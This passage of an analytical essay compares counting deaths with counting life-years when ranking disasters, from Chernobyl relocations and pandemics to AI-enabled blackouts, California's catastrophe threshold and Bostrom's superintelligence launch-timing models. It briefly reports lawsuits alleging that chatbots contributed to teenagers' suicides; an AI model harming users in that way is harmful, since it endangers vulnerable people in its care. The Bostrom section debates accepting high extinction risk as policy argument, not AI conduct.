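Regulators in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands count deaths when they limit the risk of large industrial accidents. They set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill a given number of people.

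### The cost of a ton of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020) calculated the part that comes from deaths due to heat and cold and from what people spend to protect themselves. They began with EPA's VSL of $10.95 million, converted it into a value per life-year and adjusted it for local incomes. They repeated the calculation with a VSL that is the same at every age, which the US government prefers.

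| Emissions scenario | Cost per ton, by life-years | Cost per ton, with one value per death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | $17.1 | $14.9 |
| High | $36.6 | $65.1 |

Counting deaths instead of life-years raises the cost by 78% with high emissions but lowers it by 13% with moderate emissions. The effect can go either way because old people are more vulnerable to both heat and cold. Counting life-years gives less weight to old people who die in heatwaves, but also to those who survive because winters are milder.

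Whether climate change's effect on mortality in Europe is a net harm depends on the unit. Carleton and colleagues project that by 2100, with high emissions, the effect would be a net benefit equivalent to 4.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year, mainly because fewer old people would die of cold. If the effect is counted in life-years and converted to money, it becomes a loss of 0.1% of GDP, because the deaths of younger people on hot days count for more.

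The uncertainty is larger than either difference. In the high scenario, the middle half of the estimates runs from −$7.8 to $73.0 when deaths are valued by life-years lost, and from −$3.0 to $139.0 when every death has the same value. Adjusting for income may also matter more than adjusting for age. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) finds that how one values lives in poor and rich countries is now the most consequential choice in the calculation. A plain death count avoids both adjustments. For example, *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler 2021) estimated that emitting 4,434 tons in 2020 would cause about one death by the end of the century.

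### Moving people after a nuclear accident

The Soviet authorities permanently moved about 335,000 people away from Chernobyl, 115,000 of them in 1986 and 220,000 from 1990. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, concluded that only 9% to 22% of these moves were justified. They found no justification for the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

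The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that people would pay for the life expectancy it adds. A value above 1 suggests overspending, according to the South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems*. At Chernobyl, relocation passed the test only for people who would have lost nine months or more of life expectancy by staying. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* gives their number as 31,000, or 72,000 if the authorities moved a whole community whenever one in twenty of its residents would lose that much. Another 85,000 people who moved in 1986 would have lost three months on average by staying.

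Almost nobody would have lost exactly three months, because that figure is an average. Philip Thomas, who developed the J-value, explains in the University of Bristol's *Evacuating a nuclear disaster area is (usually) a waste of time* that someone who dies of a radiation-induced cancer loses about 20 years. An average loss of three months therefore means that about one person in 80 dies of such a cancer and the rest lose nothing. Among 85,000 people, that is about 1,060 deaths, so the benefit of moving them can be counted as three months per person on average, which sounds trivial, or as about a thousand lives saved.

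Counting deaths would change the conclusion for some of these people, but not most. If the VSL is $10 million, a death that shortens a life by 20 years costs $500,000 per lost year, about twice the $244,000 under a constant VSLY. Doubling the benefit would lower the nine-month threshold to between four and five months. Some of the 85,000 would then qualify, since three months is only their average loss. Nobody in the second relocation would qualify, because even the 900 most exposed people would have lost only three months. The finding that the authorities moved too many people does not depend on the unit alone.

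Relocation also kills people. Callen and McKenna report that about 50 patients died during or shortly after the Fukushima evacuation because they lacked medical support, and that long displacement raised death rates among the elderly. Counting deaths gives these victims more weight than counting life-years does, so it makes the harms of evacuation look larger as well as the benefits.

Counting life-years also shows who gains most from evacuation. Oka (2020), in *Appraisal of the Measures to Avert Health Risks*, calculated the loss of life expectancy per unit of radiation at different ages. At 20 millisieverts, the yearly dose at which Japan ordered people to leave, a child under 10 loses about 26 days on average and someone over 50 loses about two. A government that counted life-years might move families with children and let older people stay. Oka also found that most of Japan's protective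 measures cost more than 100 million yen per life-year saved. Banning the sale of contaminated vegetables cost 8 million yen per life-year saved in March 2011, but 100 million by May, when the contamination had fallen.

### What the public has objected to

The 2003 protests are weaker evidence against counting years than they first appear. Environmentalists joined them because a lower value for old people's deaths made pollution rules look less worthwhile. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* made the same complaint, calling the discount a "cynical tool". Nobody knows how many of the protesters would have objected if the discount had led to cleaner air.

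But the objection has lasted in the United States. In 2010, Congress barred a federal institute that funds medical research from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide which treatments to recommend. In 2022, it prohibited Medicare from using research in drug price negotiations in a way that treats extending the life of an old, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

NICE has counted QALYs since soon after its creation in 1999. Governments have kept the unit despite many angry campaigns, usually by patients whose drug NICE had rejected. This may be partly because of how NICE presents the numbers. It publishes a price for a year of healthy life, which is the same for everyone before the adjustment for severity, but no price for the life of a 75-year-old. EPA published a price for the life of a person over 70 that was $1.4 million lower than for anyone younger. Its analysis also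 valued each year of an old person's life more highly, but protesters printed the 37% discount for people over 70 on their stickers.

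## How does the unit change the ranking of AI harms?

Counting life-years instead of deaths makes harms that kill mostly young people, such as some epidemics and wars, look about four to six times worse relative to blackouts, which kill mostly old people. This can reverse the ranking of two harms if their death tolls are fairly close. But estimates of how many people an AI catastrophe would kill differ by factors of thousands, so the death toll usually affects the ranking far more than the victims' ages do.

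Nobody has a list of victims from an AI catastrophe, so an analyst has to estimate the victims' ages from past events that resemble what an AI system might cause or help cause.

### Epidemics

The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could be young or old, depending on the pathogen. Average age at death varies widely even among influenza pandemics. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) puts it at about 27 in 1918, 62 in 1968 and 37 in 2009, compared with about 76 in an ordinary flu season.

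The 1918 pandemic is a natural model for the worst biological attack, but its age pattern was unusual. In *Age-specific mortality patterns across influenza pandemics*, Steele, Tilstra and colleagues used death records from 48 populations. In every population they studied for 1918, excess death rates peaked among adults aged 25 to 39. They found no such peak anywhere in 1957, 1968 or 2009. An analyst who assumes that a new pandemic would mainly kill young adults is therefore relying on one of four precedents.

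Even within a pandemic like that of 1918, the choice of unit can change which group suffers most. *Adaptive Vaccination Strategies to Mitigate Pandemic Influenza* simulates such a pandemic in Mexico and gives about 500 deaths per 100,000 people aged 20 to 39 and 420 per 100,000 children aged 5 or under. The young adults fare worse by deaths, but with American life expectancies they would lose about 25,000 life-years per 100,000 people, and the children about 32,000.

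The 2009 flu pandemic shows how changing the unit can reverse a ranking. Critics had accused the World Health Organization of overreacting to a mild disease, but Viboud and colleagues argued that counting only deaths missed much of the harm. They estimated American deaths from the weekly share of deaths in 122 cities that doctors attributed to pneumonia and influenza. Their low estimate of 7,500 covers only those two causes, and their high estimate of 44,100 covers all causes. They then converted deaths to life-years using the ages of 468 laboratory-confirmed victims from several countries. This gave between 334,000 and 1.97 million life-years lost, or about 45 years per death in both cases.

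The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the pandemic killed about 12,000 people in the US, a third of the 36,000 who die in an average flu season. At 45 years each, those deaths add up to 540,000 life-years lost. Someone who dies at 76 loses about 12 years, so the 36,000 seasonal deaths add up to about 430,000. By this rough comparison, the pandemic killed far fewer people than seasonal flu but took more years of life.

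Dutch data do not show the same reversal in ranking. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, which used one method for both kinds of flu, estimated 612 deaths and 15,845 life-years lost in the 2009 pandemic, and 1,956 deaths and 17,908 life-years lost in an average season. Each pandemic death took 2.8 times as many life-years on average, but seasonal flu killed 3.2 times as many people, so it also took slightly more life-years in total.

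Dutch victims of the pandemic lost about 26 years of life each, compared with 45 in the American estimate for the same virus. The most likely reason is that the Dutch researchers estimated deaths in each age group from national death records, while the American team took the ages from confirmed cases. If doctors tested young patients more often than old ones, the American figure is too high. It is especially doubtful for the high estimate, which includes people with heart disease and other chronic conditions whose deaths the flu triggered. The Dutch death counts are also very uncertain, with ranges of 266 to 958 for the pandemic and 0 to 3,990 for a normal season.

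The ages of smallpox victims are harder to predict from history. When the disease was common, it killed mainly children, because most adults had already survived it. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972 and the disease was gone worldwide by 1980, so few people under about 54 are now immune. It is reasonable to assume that the victims of an outbreak now would be a cross-section of the population, with an average age of about 40 and an average of 41 years left to live. If older people still have some protection from childhood vaccination, the average victim would be younger.

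### Blackouts and hospital cyberattacks

An AI-enabled attack on a power grid would probably kill mostly old people. During the blackout that hit New York City on 14 and 15 August 2003, deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, for a total of about 90 excess deaths (Anderson and Bell, 2012). The risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of the month, so these were not people who would have died within days anyway. According to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, and someone aged 70 has about 15 years left to live.

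The evidence from the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is less clear. Officials confirmed eight deaths, four of them from causes such as carbon monoxide and fire. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval of 28 to 300, and no detectable excess in Portugal. It estimated that 99 of the Spanish deaths were among people over 84. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's monitoring system and found a similar total of 147, but put 94 of the deaths at ages 65 to 84.

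The two studies nearly agree on the number of deaths, but the difference in ages could considerably change the number of life-years lost, since people over 84 have far fewer years left than people in their late sixties. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days early, in which case those victims lost almost no life-years. A week's data are also noisier than three days' data, so the earlier excess may have become harder to detect.

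A blackout during extreme heat could be far deadlier. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, modelled a five-day heatwave in which a city loses all power for 48 hours and regains it gradually over the next 72. They estimated about 13,250 deaths in Phoenix, compared with 19 if the power stayed on. The estimate rose from 107 to 221 in Detroit and from 2 to 6 in Atlanta. The blackout toll is highest in Phoenix because it is the hottest of the three cities and nearly every home there depends on air conditioning.

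The Phoenix figure is probably much too high. At a death rate of 0.8% a year, a city of 1.4 million people would normally have about 160 deaths in five days, so the model implies a death rate more than 80 times the normal one. The historical records it uses show an increase of only 21% on Phoenix's very hot days. Stone and colleagues also assume that everyone stays at home, but many people would leave the city or go somewhere cooler.

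They multiplied each age group's ordinary death rate by a heat effect estimated for all ages together, so the deaths would fall on much the same age groups as deaths in a normal week. In Western countries, people who die of any cause lose an average of about 9 to 12 years of life, according to life tables, so 10 years per death is a fair assumption. It may be too low for a disaster as severe as the one in Phoenix, since heat that extreme could also kill healthy adults.

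Hospital cyberattacks endanger a wider range of ages. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and collected accounts from patients and staff on Reddit. The groups at risk include people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes or hours matters, and people who depend on computerised treatment and can deteriorate quickly, such as patients with cancer or diabetes. The review also links fetal deaths to failures in monitoring systems.

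Confirmed deaths are rare, so nobody can calculate a reliable average age for the victims. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware attack had a higher mortality index in 2017, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways. A few very young victims would change the average loss a lot. If all the victims were 80, they would lose 9.4 years each, but if one in 20 were a newborn, the average loss would rise to about 13 years.

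### Chemical attacks, wars and suicides

Victims' ages are mostly guesswork for other kinds of AI harm. A chemical weapon released in a crowded place might kill a cross-section of the population, with about 41 life-years lost per death. In a war that an AI system helped to start, soldiers aged about 25 would lose 55 years each. If the war killed mainly civilians, the average would be closer to 41.

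Chatbots may also contribute to suicides. Parents have alleged this in lawsuits against Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old, and OpenAI, over the death of a 16-year-old. An American who dies at 15 loses about 65 years of life. Other suits concern adults, so a typical victim may lose fewer years.

Suicides in general also take many life-years per death. Ljung, Grünewald and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of years of life lost to 1,565 suicides*, found that a suicide in Sweden in 2020 took, on average, about four times as many life-years as a death from COVID-19. But COVID-19 killed 10,650 people there, 6.8 times as many as suicide, so it still ranked higher in life-years, taking about 1.7 times as many.

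### Ten thousand deaths of each kind

The table gives each harm the same death toll, so a death count would rank them all equally. The last column gives each harm's break-even ratio with a blackout in a heatwave.

| Harm | Basis for the victims' ages | Years per death | Life-years lost in 10,000 deaths | Heatwave-blackout deaths equal to one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicides of teenage chatbot users | Assumption: all aged 15 | 65 | 650,000 | 6.5 |
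| War between armies | Assumption: all aged 25 | 55 | 550,000 | 5.5 |
| Pandemic like 1918 | Average age of 27 (Viboud and colleagues) | 53 | 530,000 | 5.3 |
| Pandemic like 2009, American estimate | Viboud and colleagues | 45 | 450,000 | 4.5 |
| Smallpox | Assumption: cross-section of the population | 41 | 410,000 | 4.1 |
| Chemical release in a crowd | Assumption: cross-section of the population | 41 | 410,000 | 4.1 |
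| Pandemic like 2009, Dutch estimate | *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* | 26 | 260,000 | 2.6 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | Average for 81 countries (Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues) | 16 | 160,000 | 1.6 |
| Blackout like New York in 2003 | Assumption: all aged 70, based on the most vulnerable group | 15 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Hospital cyberattack | Assumption: 19 in 20 aged 80, the rest newborn | 13 | 130,000 | 1.3 |
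| Blackout in a heatwave | Assumption: same ages as ordinary deaths | 10 | 100,000 | 1 |

The table also gives the ratio for any other pair. For a war between armies and a blackout like New York's, it is 55 ÷ 15, or 3.7.

The life-years figures come from several life tables, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. I used assumptions for some rows because better records don't exist, but the order of the main groups is fairly reliable.

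Adjusting for illness would most reduce the figures at the bottom of the table, because old victims of blackouts are often frail. If the heatwave's victims lost 28% fewer years than the life table gives, as COVID-19 victims did in the Dutch records, the break-even ratio with a pandemic like the one in 1918 would rise from 5.3 to 7.4.

If the estimate for Phoenix is correct, a blackout there would kill 13,250 people and take 132,500 life-years. A pandemic like that of 1918 would take as many life-years with 2,500 deaths. If the pandemic killed between 2,500 and 13,250 people, the blackout would be worse by deaths but the pandemic would be worse by life-years. Outside that range, the ranking is the same in either unit.

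Whether biological harms move above infrastructure harms therefore depends on the pathogen. A pandemic with the age pattern of COVID-19 has a break-even ratio of about 1.1 with a blackout like New York's, so switching units would rarely change their order.

### How much the unit can matter

Most victims of disasters lose between about 5 and 80 years of life. *How should health benefits be aggregated?* (2021), an economics lecturer's blog post, compares a five-year-old who would have lived to 85 with an 85-year-old who would have lived to 90. The child loses 16 times as many years. Few disasters kill only small children or only people of 85, so 16 is close to the largest factor by which counting life-years instead of deaths can change the comparison between two disasters. The ratios in the table are more typical.

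Death tolls vary much more. Stone and colleagues' estimates for the same kind of blackout differ about 2,200-fold between Atlanta and Phoenix. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 casualties. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, tens of thousands of times as many. Even for the 2009 pandemic, where Viboud and colleagues were estimating past deaths in a country with good records, their high estimate was six times their low one.

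How often the choice of unit changes the ranking of two harms depends on the break-even ratio. Suppose each harm could kill anywhere from 100 to 1 million people, with each factor of ten equally likely and the two death tolls independent. The ranking then flips in about one case in 23 if the ratio is 1.5, about one in six if it is 5.3, and about one in four if it is 16.

Risk assessors also have to estimate how likely each harm is, which adds more uncertainty. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose calculating the expected yearly harm from each way of misusing a model as:

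*N* × *P* × *h*

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The victims' ages affect only *h*. For cyberattacks, the calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold range is larger than any ratio in the table, and it concerns harm that is already happening. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a number.

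They measure *h* in a unit chosen separately for each kind of risk. That is enough to show whether a new model makes cyberattacks worse, but comparing cyberattacks with biological attacks requires a common unit.

The limit of 16 does not hold if the victims were about to die anyway. Someone who dies a month early in a blackout loses less than a six-hundredth of the life-years that a typical victim of the 1918 pandemic lost. Nursing-home residents are a less extreme case. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that age made no significant difference to the rise in mortality among residents who lost power after Hurricane Irma. If residents have two years left, as Ioannidis and colleagues assumed, about 27 of their deaths equal one death in a pandemic like 1918 when counted in life-years. For disasters that kill mostly very frail people, the choice of unit can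 matter as much as a large error in the death toll.

### A threshold of 2,000 life-years

Suppose California replaced "more than 50 people" with "more than 2,000 life-years", which is 50 deaths at 40 years each. The number of deaths needed to cross the threshold would then depend on who died:

| Victims | Deaths needed to exceed 2,000 life-years |
| --- | --- |
| Newborns | 26 |
| Teenagers aged 15 | 31 |
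| Soldiers aged 25 | 37 |
| Victims of a pandemic like 1918 | 38 |
| Cross-section of the population | 49 |
| Victims of a pandemic like COVID-19 | 126 |
| Victims of a blackout like New York's | 134 |
| Victims of a blackout in a heatwave | 201 |
| People aged 80 | 213 |

If the law counted life-years instead of deaths, an attack that killed 40 children at a school would newly count as a catastrophe, as would one that killed 40 young soldiers, a loss of 2,200 life-years. Suicides of chatbot users would probably fall outside the definition under either unit, because they are separate incidents and the law covers only certain kinds of conduct by a model.

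Some blackouts would no longer count under a threshold of 2,000 life-years. New York's 90 deaths in 2003 come to about 1,350 life-years, so a similar blackout caused by an AI system would cross the present threshold but not the new one. Spain's 167 excess deaths in 2025 would reach 2,000 only if the victims lost an average of 12 years each, which is unlikely if most of them were over 84. The modelled blackout in Detroit, with 221 deaths and 2,210 life-years lost, would still narrowly count.

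The new threshold would matter only for incidents near the bottom of the scale. An event that killed more than 212 people would cross both thresholds unless its victims had fewer years left, on average, than 80-year-olds. An event that killed fewer than 26 could not cross either one on deaths alone.

### When injuries stop counting as deaths

Changing how the law counts injuries would make a much bigger difference. Serious injuries now count the same as deaths, but a threshold in life-years lost would exclude them.

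Suppose a chemical release kills 10 people and seriously injures 500. Under the present definition, that is 510 casualties, about ten times the threshold. The deaths account for about 410 life-years, far below a threshold of 2,000 life-years. If the threshold were 2,000 DALYs instead, the result would depend on how well the survivors recovered. If each lived another 41 years with a disability weighted 0.10, the injuries would add 2,050 DALYs and the release would count as a catastrophe. If they all recovered within a month, the injuries would add less than 42 DALYs, even at the maximum weight.

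The heatwave model shows the same problem. For Atlanta, Stone and colleagues estimated only 6 deaths but about 12,500 visits to emergency departments. If 1% of those visits were for serious injuries, the blackout would easily cross the present threshold, but it would fall far below it if injuries weren't counted.

In 2024, a cyberattack hit Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of harm to patients, after hospitals cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. If 50 of the 170 cases were serious injuries, a similar attack carried out by an AI system would cross the current threshold, but one death at any age would fall far short of 2,000 life-years.

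The two units differ most for brief illnesses. If an infection that puts someone in hospital for about eight days counts as a serious injury, 51 cases cross the present threshold. By Wyper and colleagues' figures, it would take about 705,000 cases to reach 2,000 DALYs, nearly 14,000 times as many. Age makes a smaller difference, since reaching 2,000 DALYs takes about eight times as many deaths among people of 80 as among newborns.

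### Noy's index of disaster losses

Ilan Noy, an economist at Victoria University of Wellington, went further and converted property damage into life-years as well. The index appeared in *A global comprehensive measure of the impact of natural hazards and disasters* (2016). In the form that Noy later used with Vu Nguyen Doan, it is:

life-years lost = Σ (92 − age at death) + *e* × *T* × *N* + (1 − *c*) × *Y* ÷ *P*

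The first term assumes that everyone who died would otherwise have lived to 92. In the second, *N* is the number of people the disaster injured, made homeless or otherwise affected, and *T* is their assumed recovery time of three years. The weight *e* is 0.054, which the World Health Organization used for anxiety about a diagnosis. Each affected person therefore counts as 0.16 life-years, so about 320 affected people count as much as one death at age 40.

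The third term divides the monetary damage, *Y*, by the country's yearly income per person, *P*. This gives the number of years an average person would have to work to earn that sum. Noy then reduces this by 75% (*c* = 0.75), because people spend much of their time on things other than paid work.

In an article for VoxEU, Noy argued that human lives should have the same value everywhere, but that losing a dollar does less harm in Luxembourg than in Somalia. Measuring disasters in dollars therefore overstates the importance of losses in rich countries. By Noy's index, disasters took about 42 million life-years annually between 1980 and 2012, and high-income countries bore 3.1% of the loss.

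Property damage can account for most of the total. Victoria University of Wellington (2015) reported that, by this method, New Zealand lost 180,000 life-years in the 2011 Canterbury earthquake. The earthquake killed 185 people, and even if all of them had been newborns, their deaths would make up less than a tenth of that figure.

*A Comprehensive Measure of Lifeyears Lost due to COVID‐19 in 2020* (Doan and Noy, 2021) compares the pandemic's first year with the average yearly loss from other disasters in 2000–2019. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that COVID-19 caused the loss of more than three times as many life-years in Asia and more than 30 times as many in Europe. For the pandemic, the paper replaces property damage with the fall in each country's economic output compared with earlier forecasts. It assumes a typical age at death of 71, or 21 lost years per victim.

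Measured in life-years, most of the pandemic's loss was economic. In the average country, lost output accounted for 0.0237 life-years per person, or almost nine days. Deaths accounted for 0.0066 life-years per person, or about two and a half days, and illness for less than an hour. Doan and Noy say this does not mean lockdowns were a mistake, since countries with more deaths also tended to have larger economic losses.

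The economic share depends heavily on *c*, which the data don't determine and which Doan and Noy themselves call "ad-hoc". At 75%, lost output makes up 78% of the total. It would make up 88% if *c* were 50%, and about 59% if *c* were 90%.

They also acknowledge that the comparison mixes two kinds of economic loss, because the figures for other disasters measure damaged buildings and roads instead of lost output. There may also be some double counting, since illness and death reduce output by keeping people from working.

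A more basic objection is that working to replace a building is different from dying sooner. Muir-Wood, in *The age of innocence*, calls it "somewhat reductive" to treat the two as the same. Someone who spends a year rebuilding a house is still alive during that year and may enjoy much of it. Poverty can shorten lives, so economic losses belong in a full account of a disaster, but Noy's formula does not estimate how many deaths they cause. Reporting the damage separately would be clearer and would let readers decide how much weight to give it.

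The index also handles age crudely. For disasters other than COVID-19, Doan and Noy lacked the victims' ages, so they used the median age of each country's population, which assumes that disasters kill people at random. But in Muir-Wood's figures, people over 75 were about eight times as likely to die as the average person in Hurricane Katrina's flooding of Louisiana and in the 2018 fire in Paradise, California. More than half the dead in the 1995 Kobe earthquake were over 60, a group that made up only 18% of the population. For disasters like these, the index overstates the years lost per death.

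The two thresholds in California's law happen to be nearly equal on this index. With American income at about $90,000 per person, $1 billion in property damage counts as about 2,800 life-years, and 50 deaths at age 40 count as 2,600. But if *c* were 90% instead of 75%, the same damage would count as only 1,100 life-years. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person, it would count as 250,000 with *c* at Noy's 75%, equal to about 4,800 deaths at age 40.

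## What does the choice mean if everyone could die?

If an AI catastrophe killed people of every age in equal proportion, deaths and life-years would give the same ranking. The rankings differ when the same AI might also greatly lengthen lives, because counting life-years can then make even a very high risk of extinction look worth taking. Neither unit includes the people who would never be born.

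### When the victims are a cross-section of humanity

Suppose an event kills a share *s* of a population of *N* people, regardless of age. On average, the victims have the same number of years left, *e*, as everyone else, so:

life-years lost = *s* × *N* × *e*

When two such events are compared, *N* and *e* cancel out and only the shares remain. The break-even ratio is 1.

About 8.3 billion people are alive now. If they have an average of 40 years left, human extinction would take about 332 billion life-years from them. An event that killed a tenth of them would cause 830 million deaths and take about 33 billion life-years.

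The figure of 40 years comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result. Turner and colleagues list this shortcut as an error. The true average is probably a few years higher, and using IHME's standard life table would raise the 40-year figure by something like 40%. Either change would raise the total for every cross-section event by the same proportion, so the ranking wouldn't change.

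If a disaster killed nearly everyone, the victims' ages would be close to those of the whole population, whatever the cause. If 95% of humanity died, the victims would lose an average of 38 to 42 years of life each, even if the survivors were all newborns or all very old. If half of humanity died, the average could still vary by a factor of about two, depending on the victims' ages.

### A 97% risk of extinction

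Bostrom, a philosopher, asks whether people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that level for life, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today if:

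(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%

At a 97% risk, each person can expect 42 more years of life on average, two more than without superintelligence. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

Counting deaths doesn't give a single answer to the same question, because the result depends on when the counting stops. The table uses Bostrom's annual death rates of 1 in 40 without superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 with it.

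| Count closes after | Highest risk at which launching means fewer deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.4% |
| 10 years | 22% |
| 40 years | 62% |
| 100 years | 91% |

Officials usually stop counting deaths from a disaster within a year or so. With that cutoff, counting deaths is far more cautious than counting life-years. If officials kept counting for a century, a death count would be almost as permissive as a life-years count.

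### Waiting for AI to become safer

Few people think the only choice is between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, the figure is 3.4%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

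| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress can mean a shorter wait than moderate progress, because there is little to wait for.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, so 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75% of the population, or 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most people are young enough to be in little danger yet. Using 0.75% in the formula raises the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but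 the best wait is still years rather than months.

Bostrom also considers three changes to how the years count. He discounts future years, usually at 3%. He allows life after superintelligence to be better than life now, for instance twice as good. He also gives additional years diminishing value, so ten more years matter less to someone who already has 1,390 than to someone who has 30. The first two rows below are his, and the others apply his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

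| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| 1,400 years with superintelligence | 97% |
| 60 years with superintelligence | 33% |
| 1,400 years, concave value | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with life twice as good and concave value | 61% |

Discounting matters most. At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the US government's guidance, the highest risk worth taking would be 26% if life were no better than it is now.

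In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a system powerful enough to launch, because they can run tests on that system. He therefore often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be longer if tests keep failing.

He acknowledges that the models count only people who already exist. He also notes that they assume a single decision-maker can set the launch date, when in practice a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note on the online version, he says he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

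### Old people and young people want different dates

Older people have fewer years to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years. With US life expectancies, an 80-year-old would gain from launching if the risk of death were below 68%, but a 25-year-old would gain only if it were below 27%.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, partly because he thinks people with few years left are badly off. The fair innings view gives priority to people who have lived few years, so it would favour a later launch. Bostrom rejects giving people priority because they have lived fewer years. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and their claims to it seem equally strong, although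 one has lived half as long as the other.

The example is an objection to Bognar's version of fair innings, in which each year already lived weakens a person's claim, but not to the formula that Adler and colleagues use, which compares whole lifetimes and so treats the two patients the same. But in an AI catastrophe, the 10-year-old would die at 10 and the 20-year-old at 20, so the formula would count the younger one's death as worse.

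That formula also makes the gamble less attractive. For a 30-year-old who would live to 70 without superintelligence and to 1,430 with it, the highest risk worth taking is 91% if the analyst uses square roots of lifetimes. A higher γ means a stronger preference for people with shorter lives. The highest risk worth taking falls to 60% when γ is 1.5, the median in the French survey, and to 18% when γ is 3.

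Bostrom considers a view close to Harris's threshold, that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. He accepts that this view would justify a much longer wait, but thinks people who hold it confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their remaining years, but little evidence of how anyone would value their thousandth year.

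### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader objected that this has a terrible implication. Suppose someone could kill 97% of people now and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average is again 42 years, so the simple model scores this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the killing monstrous. The reader argued that the 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants.

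In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thought there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and letting technology advance, even if the outcomes score the same. Killing 97% of people would also leave a huge inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people care about even if everyone had the same chance of surviving beforehand.

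The reader answered that launching at high risk is also optimal in the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when it reaches 32%. Launching then would give people an average of 774 more years, but with nearly a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

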